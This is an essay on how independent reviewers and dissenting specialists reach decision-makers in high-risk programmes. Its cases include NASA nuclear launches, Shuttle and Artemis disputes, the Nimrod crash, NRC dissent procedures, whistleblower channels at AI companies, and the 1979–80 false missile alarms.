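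Any independence has to come from the review, because nobody who could authorise SR-1 is clearly outside the programme. In Tier II the decision belongs to NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, who introduced the mission himself. In Tier III it would go to the White House science office. Under an April 2026 memorandum (White House, 2026), that office coordinates a national effort to put more reactors into space.

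The April memorandum asks agencies to find "efficiencies" in safety analysis and launch approval, including accepting one another's safety analyses. It doesn't change the three tiers, and neither does the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), issued in August, which doesn't mention nuclear payloads. The 2019 process therefore appears to stand, but it has had little use. The board expected to review DRACO, a military reactor mission, first, but SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative* reports that the administration cancelled it in 2025.

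### Cassini and the older panel

Under the older rules, reviewers did more of the work themselves. NASA's Cassini spacecraft left for Saturn on 15 October 1997 with about 73 pounds (33 kg) of plutonium dioxide. It was due to fly close to Earth in 1999 to gain speed, and opponents feared it might hit the atmosphere instead. GAO's *Power Sources for Deep Space Probes* (1998) records the programme's estimates.

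| Accident | Estimated chance | Extra cancer deaths over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Release of plutonium early in the launch | 1 in 1,490 | Fewer than 1 |
| Release late in the launch or in Earth orbit | 1 in 476 | Fewer than 1 |
| Re-entry during the Earth flyby | Under 1 in 1 million | 120 |
| Re-entry years later, after loss of control | 1 in 5 million | 120 |

NASA formed a review panel shortly after the programme began in October 1989. It had four coordinators, a technical adviser from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and about 50 experts from government and outside. They checked the programme's analyses, performed their own, and reported no significant differences. A separate group of independent experts examined the flyby estimate and called it sound and reasonable. The White House science office sought further opinions, then approved the launch in the month it took place.

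This agreement is reassuring, but "no significant differences" does not specify how close the two sets of estimates were. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether the panel would have called the difference significant if it had put the late-launch risk at 1 in 250. An official who saw both numbers could have judged for themselves whether the difference was significant.

By a rough calculation, Cassini carried more than 100 times the maximum quantity for Tier I, so it would be at least Tier II today. The estimates in the table don't show whether it would be Tier III, because they are for deaths across a population, whereas the 2019 rules depend on the dose to the worst-exposed person.

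The older rules sent nearly all nuclear launches to the White House. Kelvin Droegemeier, the science office's director, said the new policy aimed for rigorous assessment "without excessive redundancy or wasted time and cost", according to the American Institute of Physics. The Cassini result partly supports him, since years of separate analysis ended in agreement.

The new board may point out where more analysis is needed, but the memorandum does not task it with "repeating or conducting its own analysis". John Fulton's team at Sandia National Laboratories prepared a mission's main safety analysis under the older rules. In Federal News Network's *Measuring the safety of nuclear space launches* (2024), he said that the old panel checked such work with its own analyses, while the new board is "merely reviewing" the mission's report.

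The restriction is slightly looser than that. According to Shockley's *Literature Review* (2023), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the board reads the memorandum as allowing small calculations on particular points. The board's guidance gives 20 hours of effort as an example of a limit. That is enough time to see how much a result changes when one assumption is changed, but not to rebuild a model of an exploding rocket.

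In other respects the new arrangement is stronger. The old panel was formed anew for each mission, whereas the standing board is building a record of past reviews, which could prevent the kind of forgetting that preceded the loss of Columbia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no launches of its own, is now an equal member. Members in the minority can forward written objections with the board's evaluation. NASA's rules also allow more time between the final safety report and launch. Cassini's report came out in May 1997, only five months before launch, and would now be due a year before.

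However, the sponsoring agency chairs the review of its own mission. For SR-1, the chair will be a NASA employee, though the safety chief, not the programme, appoints the chair. Shockley also distinguishes members that do not sponsor government nuclear launches, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, from NASA and the Defense Department, which do, and from the Energy Department, which supplies the power sources.

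### How much a second reviewer adds

Whether the old panel's separate analyses were worth their cost depends on how often two reviewers miss the same things.

For example, if two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a safety analysis and their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12% (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent second reviewer would find 16 of those, while a correlated one would find eight.

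A less capable second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Someone who misses half of all faults, but independently of the first reviewer, would leave ten out of 100 undetected, compared with 12 for the more skilled reviewer whose misses are correlated with the first reviewer's.

Shared data are probably the most common source of correlated errors. At NASA, the programme's manager compiles the information about the rocket that the safety analysts need. If that information understates how often an engine fails, the analysts' risk estimate will be too low, and a board that reviews only their report will probably not notice. Such a board is likely to be much better at finding omissions, such as a whole type of accident that the analysts left out, because its members come from seven agencies and have seen different things go wrong.

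Shared models have a similar effect. If the programme and its reviewers use the same software to model how plutonium dust spreads, a mistake in it will produce the same error in both sets of results. Accepting another agency's analysis, as the White House wants, could carry a single error through several missions. NASA sensibly requires the programme to obtain an assessment before reusing an earlier analysis, covering the gaps that reviewers found in it and what has been learned since. Review bodies inside AI companies face the same difficulty if they see only the developer's own test results.

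The programme's timetable can also correlate people's errors, even when they use different data and models. If a test won't finish before the launch date, the programme and everyone reviewing it will do without the result.

Full duplication is expensive and may well be wasteful for a familiar power source on a familiar rocket. It would be cheaper to let the board choose one or two accidents and have someone recalculate them with different data and software. For a new reactor like SR-1, that recalculation would surely take more than 20 hours.

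### Assessments that nobody may edit

Even a fully independent finding can change before it reaches senior decision-makers. The annual assessment of US nuclear weapons guards directly against this. The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, each assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons they are responsible for. They also state whether resolving a doubt requires an underground nuclear test, which the United States has not conducted since 1992. The commander of US Strategic Command, whose forces would use the weapons, writes a separate assessment.

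President Clinton began the practice in 1995, and Congress wrote it into law in 2002. The directors' reports go first to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who must pass them to the President unaltered but can express disagreement in their own comments. The reports then go to Congress.

This protects against what happened before Challenger's last flight, when William Lucas's subordinates told him that the two sides had resolved a concern raised by Thiokol engineers. Under a rule like the one for nuclear weapons, they could still have said they thought the matter was closed, but Lucas would also have had the engineers' recommendation in their own words. The rule also makes it hard for a director to claim later that someone else toned down a warning.

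It does nothing about the steps before the director signs. Hundreds of specialists contribute to each assessment, and their doubts can fail to reach the director in the ways described earlier. The directors also aren't outsiders, since their laboratories designed the weapons and depend on the Energy Department for money. The law therefore requires each director to use a "red team", a group of experts who challenge the assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore also check each other's weapons, which should help because they are old rivals with different designs.

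These assessments certify the condition of weapons. A favourable one means that a weapon should work if a president orders its use, but it neither authorises a launch nor provides a reason for one. In practice, the assessments affect decisions about repairs, replacements and whether to test.

### NASA's technical authorities

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements as well as its schedule and budget. The people who needed to launch could therefore waive requirements that would have prevented a launch. In 2003 the Board recommended an independent authority that would control the requirements and decide on every waiver.

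In 2005, NASA first gave this power to designated experts who answered to the agency's chief engineer. A year later, it moved most of the power to the field centres, where the relevant engineers worked. The engineering, safety and medical officials who now serve as technical authorities have reporting lines and funding outside the programmes they oversee.

For example, a mission that wants relief from one of NASA's nuclear safety requirements must ask the safety chief, who is the lead technical authority for safety, rather than its own managers. If such a rule had covered the booster seals in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy could not have kept waiving his own launch constraint without persuading someone who had no launch date to meet.

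A technical authority drawn from the same engineers might also have come to accept the erosion, and if it had refused, the Administrator could still have overruled it.

Formal authority also does not guarantee access to information. Nearly two decades after these reforms, NASA's outside teams complained of being excluded during the Starliner flight.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after complaints that the armed services were buying weapons that had passed only easy tests. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a system under conditions close to combat. The director answers to the Secretary of Defense rather than to the officials who buy weapons, and also reports to Congress.

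The services' own test agencies run most of the trials, so the office works from the same data as they do. But the director must approve the test plans for major systems in advance, which gives the office some control over what the data will include, an advantage over a reviewer who sees only the finished report.

Before a major weapon goes into full production, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for use. The director cannot stop the Pentagon from buying the weapon, but Congress will know what the director thought. In November 2000 the director's office judged the V-22 Osprey effective but not suitable, largely because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. After a fatal crash the next month, the Pentagon postponed full production, so it's hard to tell how much the report would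 have achieved alone.

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Defenders of the cuts also argue that the services already have professional testers, and that extra tests delay equipment troops need now, which can lead to deaths too.

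Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes. The office had more than 200 programmes on its list, or over four for each remaining member of staff. Critics also said that troops would discover any faults the office missed.

Both sides are partly right about redundancy. The office probably added little where it merely rechecked the services' calculations. It was valuable mainly because it approved test plans and reported to people who were not buying the weapon, whereas the services' testers belong to organisations that usually want it. The law still requires the director to do both, but a director with half the staff and no contractors will have less time to question each plan and will have to rely more on what the services provide. The office could then become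 more likely to make the same errors as the services, even if its formal independence did not change.

### The adviser who had not read the reports

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people aboard died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot duct near one of the tanks, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

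The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. This work should have drawn attention to the duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it had been the best chance to prevent the accident.

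BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with little more than a note that they needed further work. According to Haddon-Cave, its representatives did not tell the customer those proportions at the 2004 meeting where they presented the work as finished. The ministry's project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ did not read the reports or otherwise check the work, sent someone poorly briefed to the meeting, and then supported the sign-off. The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the duct "tolerable".

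An adviser who endorses a report unread makes the same errors as its authors, so the correlation in the earlier calculation is 1. If the authors miss 20% of the faults, the same 20% remain after the review. The official may be worse off than with no reviewer, because a second signature makes further questions seem unnecessary.

QinetiQ was a separate company and did not build the aircraft, so its failure is hard to blame on the conflict of interest that independent review is supposed to remove. Haddon-Cave thought a widespread assumption of safety had undermined the whole exercise. The Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years, so the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. QinetiQ shared that assumption with the people it was advising.

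The ministry set up a separate regulator for military flying in 2010, on Haddon-Cave's recommendation. He also wanted safety cases to be much shorter, so that people would read them. A simpler precaution would have worked in 2004, when anyone at the meeting could have asked the adviser how many hazards were still open.

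## How a dissenting specialist reaches the decision maker

Someone inside the organisation often suspects a fault before an outside reviewer finds it. A dissent channel is a formal route for that person to take a disagreement above their immediate superior. When Thiokol's managers overruled Boisjoly and Thompson in 1986, the two engineers had no obvious way to take the matter to Aldrich or Moore at NASA.

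### NASA's formal dissent procedure

Under NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020), staff assessing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a "Formal Dissent". A Formal Dissent is for decisions that someone thinks are against NASA's interests and important enough for higher managers to review promptly.

The dissenter must explicitly ask for the procedure. The two sides then identify the facts they agree on, and each sets out its position, reasons and recommendation. They present this jointly to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome, or with how managers handled the matter, can appeal to the level above, and eventually to the NASA Administrator.

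The joint statement is probably the most useful part. In the valve example, both sides could agree on the test result, the single batch and the missing vacuum test, and would disagree only about whether to fly before that test is done. The official would still see those facts even if the dissenter lost the argument.

Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, list the levels at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

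| Level | Engineering | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead systems engineer | Project safety officer |
| 2 | Branch head | Branch head |
| 3 | Division chief | Division chief |
| 4 | Director of engineering | Director of safety |
| 5 | Centre director | Centre director |
| 6 | NASA chief engineer | NASA safety chief |
| 7 | Associate Administrator | Associate Administrator |
| 8 | Administrator | Administrator |

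These technical authorities try to settle a disagreement before anyone files a dissent. If someone does file, the authorities guide the dissenter through the appeals and make sure the data and the outcome are recorded. According to an older set of NASA slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the deciding manager must write the decision on the joint memorandum, send it to the dissenter and the higher managers, and put it in the project's records. Under the current handbook, anyone who overrules a lower authority or rejects a dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the levels above.

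A dissent must go through seven steps to get from the first level to the Administrator. If each step took two weeks, for example, that would take 14 weeks. In 2020 NASA added a faster path, which lets a centre director request an expedited hearing at any level, but the dissenter must first persuade the director to make the request. Some details may have changed since, because the printed expiry dates were January 2025 for the handbook and December 2025 for the interim programme rules.

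In 2026 NASA also made its Associate Administrator the chief engineer, according to ExecutiveGov, so one person now holds levels 6 and 7 of the engineering chain. Appeals should move faster, but a dissenter has one fewer person to appeal to.

Hyde and colleagues also describe "churn", their term for a strong disagreement that drags on outside the procedure. Most often, the programme has accepted a risk and people still object, but nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution. The slides present this mainly as a distraction for the programme. It could equally be a sign that people think the consequences of filing would be too serious for them.

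### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

In June 2006 NASA was preparing to launch the Shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121, and the danger was again foam from the fuel tank. Kestenbaum (2006) reported that the tank had 37 "ice-frost ramps", foam pieces of about a pound and a half (0.7 kg) each. A safety panel at the Marshall centre disputed the risk rating that Lockheed Martin, the tank's builder, had given the ramps. According to Bergin (2006), the panel expected the ramps to shed foam four times during the ascent and wanted the risk classed as "probable/catastrophic". Other NASA engineers and safety staff backed the panel, and the decision went up to the Administrator, Michael Griffin.

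Waiting for a better ramp was not simple, because a large piece blew off NASA's new design in a wind tunnel, while the old design lost only a little foam in similar conditions. Engineers believed that debris from the old ramps would weigh at most 0.2 pounds, but Spaceflight Now reported that they couldn't prove it.

At the end of a two-day flight readiness review, about 20 senior officials voted. Two of them, chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, voted "no-go". They had already opposed sending the tank to the launch site with the old ramps. Both declined to concur when they signed the flight readiness certificate. Discovery then became the first Shuttle to fly with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

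Harwood (2006) reports in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that Griffin disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" rating. Griffin gave his reasons publicly, and *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* quotes them at length. He argued that foam would not stop the Shuttle from reaching orbit, and that if it damaged the heat shield, the crew could attempt a repair or shelter on the International Space Station until a second Shuttle fetched them.

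O'Connor and Scolese accepted much of this. In a statement released by NASA (2006), they said they still wanted to redesign the ramps before the flight but believed the crew could return safely. A manager had already described their position the same way at the briefing after the review, according to a transcript on SpaceRef, which suggests they were not simply deferring to their superiors. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that the refuge and the rescue flight had persuaded them.

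The "catastrophic" rating covered both the loss of an orbiter and the loss of its crew, a distinction that became clear in the argument. The dissenters were mainly worried about the orbiter. Griffin knew this and accepted the risk under his own name. He did overrule his specialists by the test applied earlier to the valve briefing, because he could have stated their view in terms they would recognise.

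His reasoning still had a weak point, because the rescue Shuttle would presumably have needed a tank with the same kind of ramps. If foam had seriously damaged the first Shuttle, NASA would have had to launch a second crew just after learning that the risk was worse than it had thought.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. Few cases are more favourable to dissent, since O'Connor and Scolese were among NASA's most senior officials and already had votes. The Marshall panel was much further from the decision maker, and its rating reached him largely because two people of that rank agreed with it.

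### The Artemis II heat shield

Objectors were less successful in the dispute over Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972. In 2022 the Orion capsule returned from the uncrewed Artemis I mission with chunks missing from its heat shield. The public did not see clear pictures of the damage until May 2024, in an inspector general's report.

NASA's investigators concluded that the shield's material was not porous enough. *Moon Monday #257*, from jatan.space, explains that gas built up inside the material during re-entry, cracked it and broke pieces off. In December 2024 NASA announced that Artemis II would fly with the shield already attached to its capsule. Engineers changed the re-entry path to limit the build-up of heat. A different shield was possible, but a person quoted by Scientific American said it would have delayed the flight further.

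Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had been a research scientist at NASA for two decades, thought this was a mistake. He told AccuWeather that he had spent months trying to get the agency's leaders to listen. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with expertise in heat shields, had also raised concerns. NASA's formal dissent procedure is for people inside the agency, so outsiders like Camarda had no right to a joint statement or an appeal.

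Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, invited both men to NASA headquarters on 8 January 2026. They met the engineers who had investigated the damage, senior officials and the chair of an independent review team. The meeting lasted more than three hours, and Isaacman attended much of it, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by The Silicon Graybeard (2026).

Both sides agree that Isaacman began by saying he accepted the decision to fly. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda writes that he had expected a technical discussion and was not allowed to present his case. According to another passage from the Ars Technica report, in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis 2 manned despite heat shield questions*, however, Isaacman had already reviewed the data with NASA's engineers and hoped that giving the two men access to the engineers would ease their concerns. The report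 partly reassured the blogger, who had strongly opposed a crewed flight.

The engineers had a serious case, and had studied what would happen if large pieces of the shield came away completely. Isaacman may well have understood the objections before he decided. But the meeting took place 13 months after NASA announced its choice of shield and nine days before the rocket rolled out to the pad. Accepting Camarda's argument by then would have been extremely expensive, so the meeting was a poor way to test the decision, though it may have been a useful way to explain it.

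Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. The first inspection found less heat shield damage than on Artemis I, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I*. This supports NASA's analysis, which implied that the new path would reduce the damage. The safe landing alone is weaker evidence. Suppose the critics had put the chance of disaster at 5% and NASA had put it at 0.5% (illustrative figures). Someone who found the two estimates equally plausible beforehand should still give the critics' figure about a 49% chance of being right after one safe landing.

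### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It has separate procedures for disagreements before and after a decision.

NRC staff use non-concurrence while a document is still circulating for approval. Anyone who helped write or review the document can formally record a disagreement, according to an NRC poster on differing views. The NRC's current directive on the procedure makes the senior manager above the document's signer responsible for deciding, so the signer does not rule on an objection to their own document.

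A differing professional opinion usually challenges a decision or practice already in place, and a review panel examines the opinion. The NRC expects staff to try informal discussion before filing one. Filing does not affect their right to go to the Inspector General, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

Few NRC employees file non-concurrences. The NRC's chart of filings from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25 a year, during a period when the agency employed roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people.

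Dissenters sometimes win. In 2017 NRC inspectors cited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for five violations. An employee objected that no requirement applied to the issues, and the panel reviewing the objection agreed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. This dissenter thought the regulator had been too strict, so such channels do not always lead to more caution. But one case is little evidence of how often panels side with dissenters. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 comparison of channels across the federal government, found few public examples of dissent changing a policy.

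The evidence on retaliation is more worrying. In January 2018 the NRC circulated an internal study of reprisal. Renee Pedersen, who had run both procedures for years, wrote it and retired that month. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, took it as proof that staff were afraid to raise concerns. He wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, but the study was the agency's own. The NRC later listed the study among its reasons for revising the non-concurrence directive.

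In the earlier *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, the agency's Inspector General was more positive, calling non-concurrence a valuable tool that generally worked as intended. Both findings could be right, since a procedure can handle objections properly even if the people who raise them suffer for it later.

### What staff at AI companies can use

AI companies' internal policies for raising concerns mostly deal with misconduct and broken rules. OpenAI published one in 2024 that included an anonymous hotline. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously, with a route to the board if the report concerned the officer in charge. Such policies are poorly suited to a specialist who believes that a release follows every rule but is still too dangerous.

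California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They can use it to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. Under the text on FindLaw, the company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, with an exception when a report accuses one of them.

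SB 53's protection for reports about catastrophic risk covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee can probably use the reporting channel to report a violation, but only this smaller group can use it to report a danger that breaks no law. An engineer outside the group who notices such a danger may have to persuade someone in the group to report it.

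POGO distinguishes channels for informing leaders of a disagreement from channels for resolving it. NASA and the NRC have procedures for resolving disagreements, but SB 53 mostly provides ways to inform leaders of them. Directors will learn that someone has raised a concern, but nobody has to meet with the reporter and write out the agreed facts, and the reporter has no right of appeal.

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how often staff use these channels. California's Attorney General must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Until then, most of the evidence comes from people who left or lost their jobs, so we know little about concerns that companies settled quietly.

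In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes its statement that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Neither the information nor the organisation's name is public, so it is impossible to say whether this was whistleblowing or a serious breach of security. It is also unclear whether the three tried an internal channel first. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it probably would not have covered a disclosure to an outside group.

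*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the danger of relying on self-policing. An earlier article, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), describes another disputed case. In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so his reading is not neutral. But the article makes a good point that colleagues can hardly ever tell whether such a dismissal was retaliation, and the doubt alone may keep them quiet.

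David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left the company and published his criticisms in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and argued for change. He reportedly found this next to impossible because the company moved so fast, a problem that no anti-retaliation law would have solved.

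### Silence, reprisal, delay and weak objections

A low number of formal dissents could mean that people settle most disputes informally, or that they are afraid. Suppose ten specialists share a doubt and each independently has a 10% chance of filing a dissent. The chance that at least one files is about 65%. If a publicised firing cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one files falls to about 18%. A channel can therefore stop working while everyone keeps the same formal rights, and an official would see only fewer objections.

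Anonymous reporting should help, but less than it seems. If only four people know about a test result, a report that mentions it nearly identifies its author. An anonymous reporter also can't easily join a joint statement or answer questions in front of the official, which is how O'Connor and Scolese got a proper hearing. Staff probably need both named and anonymous channels, with the anonymous one as a fallback.

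Rules against retribution also have limits. NASA forbids retribution for a Formal Dissent, yet some people working on Starliner had given up objecting. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees signed a letter of "formal dissent" against cuts across the agency, and FLYING reported that the signers described a climate of fear.

Receiving too many weak objections seems a smaller danger, at least on the NRC's record. If it received 25 non-concurrences a year and spent 200 hours on each, the total would be 5,000 hours, or about three people's working time. AI companies could receive more, since their staff argue about poorly understood risks and an anonymous report takes little effort. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wants the NRC to match its effort to the safety significance of each issue and to resolve more cases without escalating them. That would save time, but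 the two sides often disagree about how significant the issue is.

Some filter on dissent is necessary, and requiring evidence is better than relying on the fear of losing a job, which mainly silences people who need the job to pay a mortgage or keep a visa. But the filter has to allow for missing evidence. NASA rules out dissent based on "vague or unyielding opposition", and a hostile manager could have used that phrase against Boisjoly, who couldn't put a number on his concern. A fair filter would accept "nobody has tested this" as a clear and sound reason for dissent.

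The hardest objection to answer is that a dissent can arrive too late. If an employee raises a concern three weeks before a model's release and directors hear of it only through quarterly reports, there is about a 23% chance (21 days out of 91) that a report falls due before the release. A company can tell its directors sooner, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so or to delay the release in the meantime. NASA's handbook doesn't list a pause as a step in the dissent process either. A simple remedy would be to list every unresolved dissent in the briefing that the authorising official signs, with the joint statement attached.

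## Nuclear attack warning, where the chain has minutes

The launch decision here is the President's order to retaliate, and the judgement that has to reach him is whether the country is really under attack. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. In that time, the military has to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and tell the President, who then has to decide whether to fire back. By comparison, an objection to a rocket flight or a model release can take weeks to reach the top.

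### From the sensors to the President

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is the fullest official account of the US chain. The two senators investigated the chain for the Senate Armed Services Committee after a run of false alarms. They describe how satellites first detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars then track the missile. Confirmation by two kinds of sensor is basic to the design, because something that fools an infrared satellite will rarely also produce a radar track.

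In 1980 the data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two posts were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars fed all four directly, while the other sensors fed only NORAD, which analysed their data and sent out the results.

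NORAD's commander then stated how confident he was that the attack was real. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that the commander's "assessed confidence" had been "no" every time.

If the data looked ambiguous or threatening, the command posts discussed them in up to three kinds of conference call, each with more senior participants than the last.

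| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether there is a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Work out what the threat is and start protecting the forces | Four |
| Missile attack | All the senior people, including the President | Respond to a threat that persists | None, then or earlier |

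The duty officers considered 147 possible threats to North America, about one every four days, and none turned out to be an attack.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, gives rough warning times for the systems of the 1960s and 1970s. It also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official, on how long Brzezinski thought the President would have to decide.

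| Step | Missile from a Soviet land base | Missile from a submarine off the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 25 to 30 minutes before impact | Shortly after launch |
| Radar picks up the missile | About 15 minutes before impact | 3 to 7 minutes before impact |
| The President decides | 3 to 7 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes |

Waiting for radar to confirm a land-based attack would leave about 15 minutes to assess it, brief the president, decide, send the order and get the missiles out of their silos. In a submarine attack, the decision alone could take all the time left. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to say that a radar had detected a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit, but the call made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or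 five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Much less is public about the present chain. The United States has since replaced many of the satellites and radars and abolished Strategic Air Command, and it keeps the exact procedures and timings secret. Missile flight times haven't changed, so the total time is probably about the same.

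### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack. It was a Soviet strike simulated by test software. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, writes that the testers ran the test on the operational system instead of the off-line backup it was meant for. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

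The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards a memorandum in which Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained to Carter how officers had caught the error. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. The satellites were working normally and reported no launches. The radars were also working and detected no submarine missiles, though NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. The conference rejected the alarm in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's assessment, possibly because its count starts or ends at a different moment.

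Accounts differ more on how far the alarm went. Smith says that the command centres notified the President, and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no missile attack conference had taken place and that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had reason to defend his department, but he was writing within two weeks of the event to Carter, who would certainly have known whether he had been notified.

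### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip in a communications computer began turning some of the zeros into 2s.

The chip first malfunctioned on 28 May, for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. It next failed on 3 June, for half an hour. The times below come from Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and are measured from the first false display at about 2:26 a.m.

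| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed |
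| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The duty officers stopped this false alarm as well. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers had three reasons to disbelieve the screens: the sensors showed no attack, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and the screens at different command posts showed different attacks.

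It took half an hour partly because NORAD's staff could not see the false missiles that NORAD was sending to everyone else. Their own screen received data by another route, and they had no display of the outgoing data. When Strategic Air Command phoned to ask about the incoming missiles, they replied that they had no sign of any.

Hart and Goldwater say that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat. But calling a conference set off preparations regardless of his reason. The Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready for take-off, and took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

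Three days later, on 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. A software patch meant to catch them did not work. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts the alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference. The Senate report lists only four, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, also says the alarm did not reach that level.

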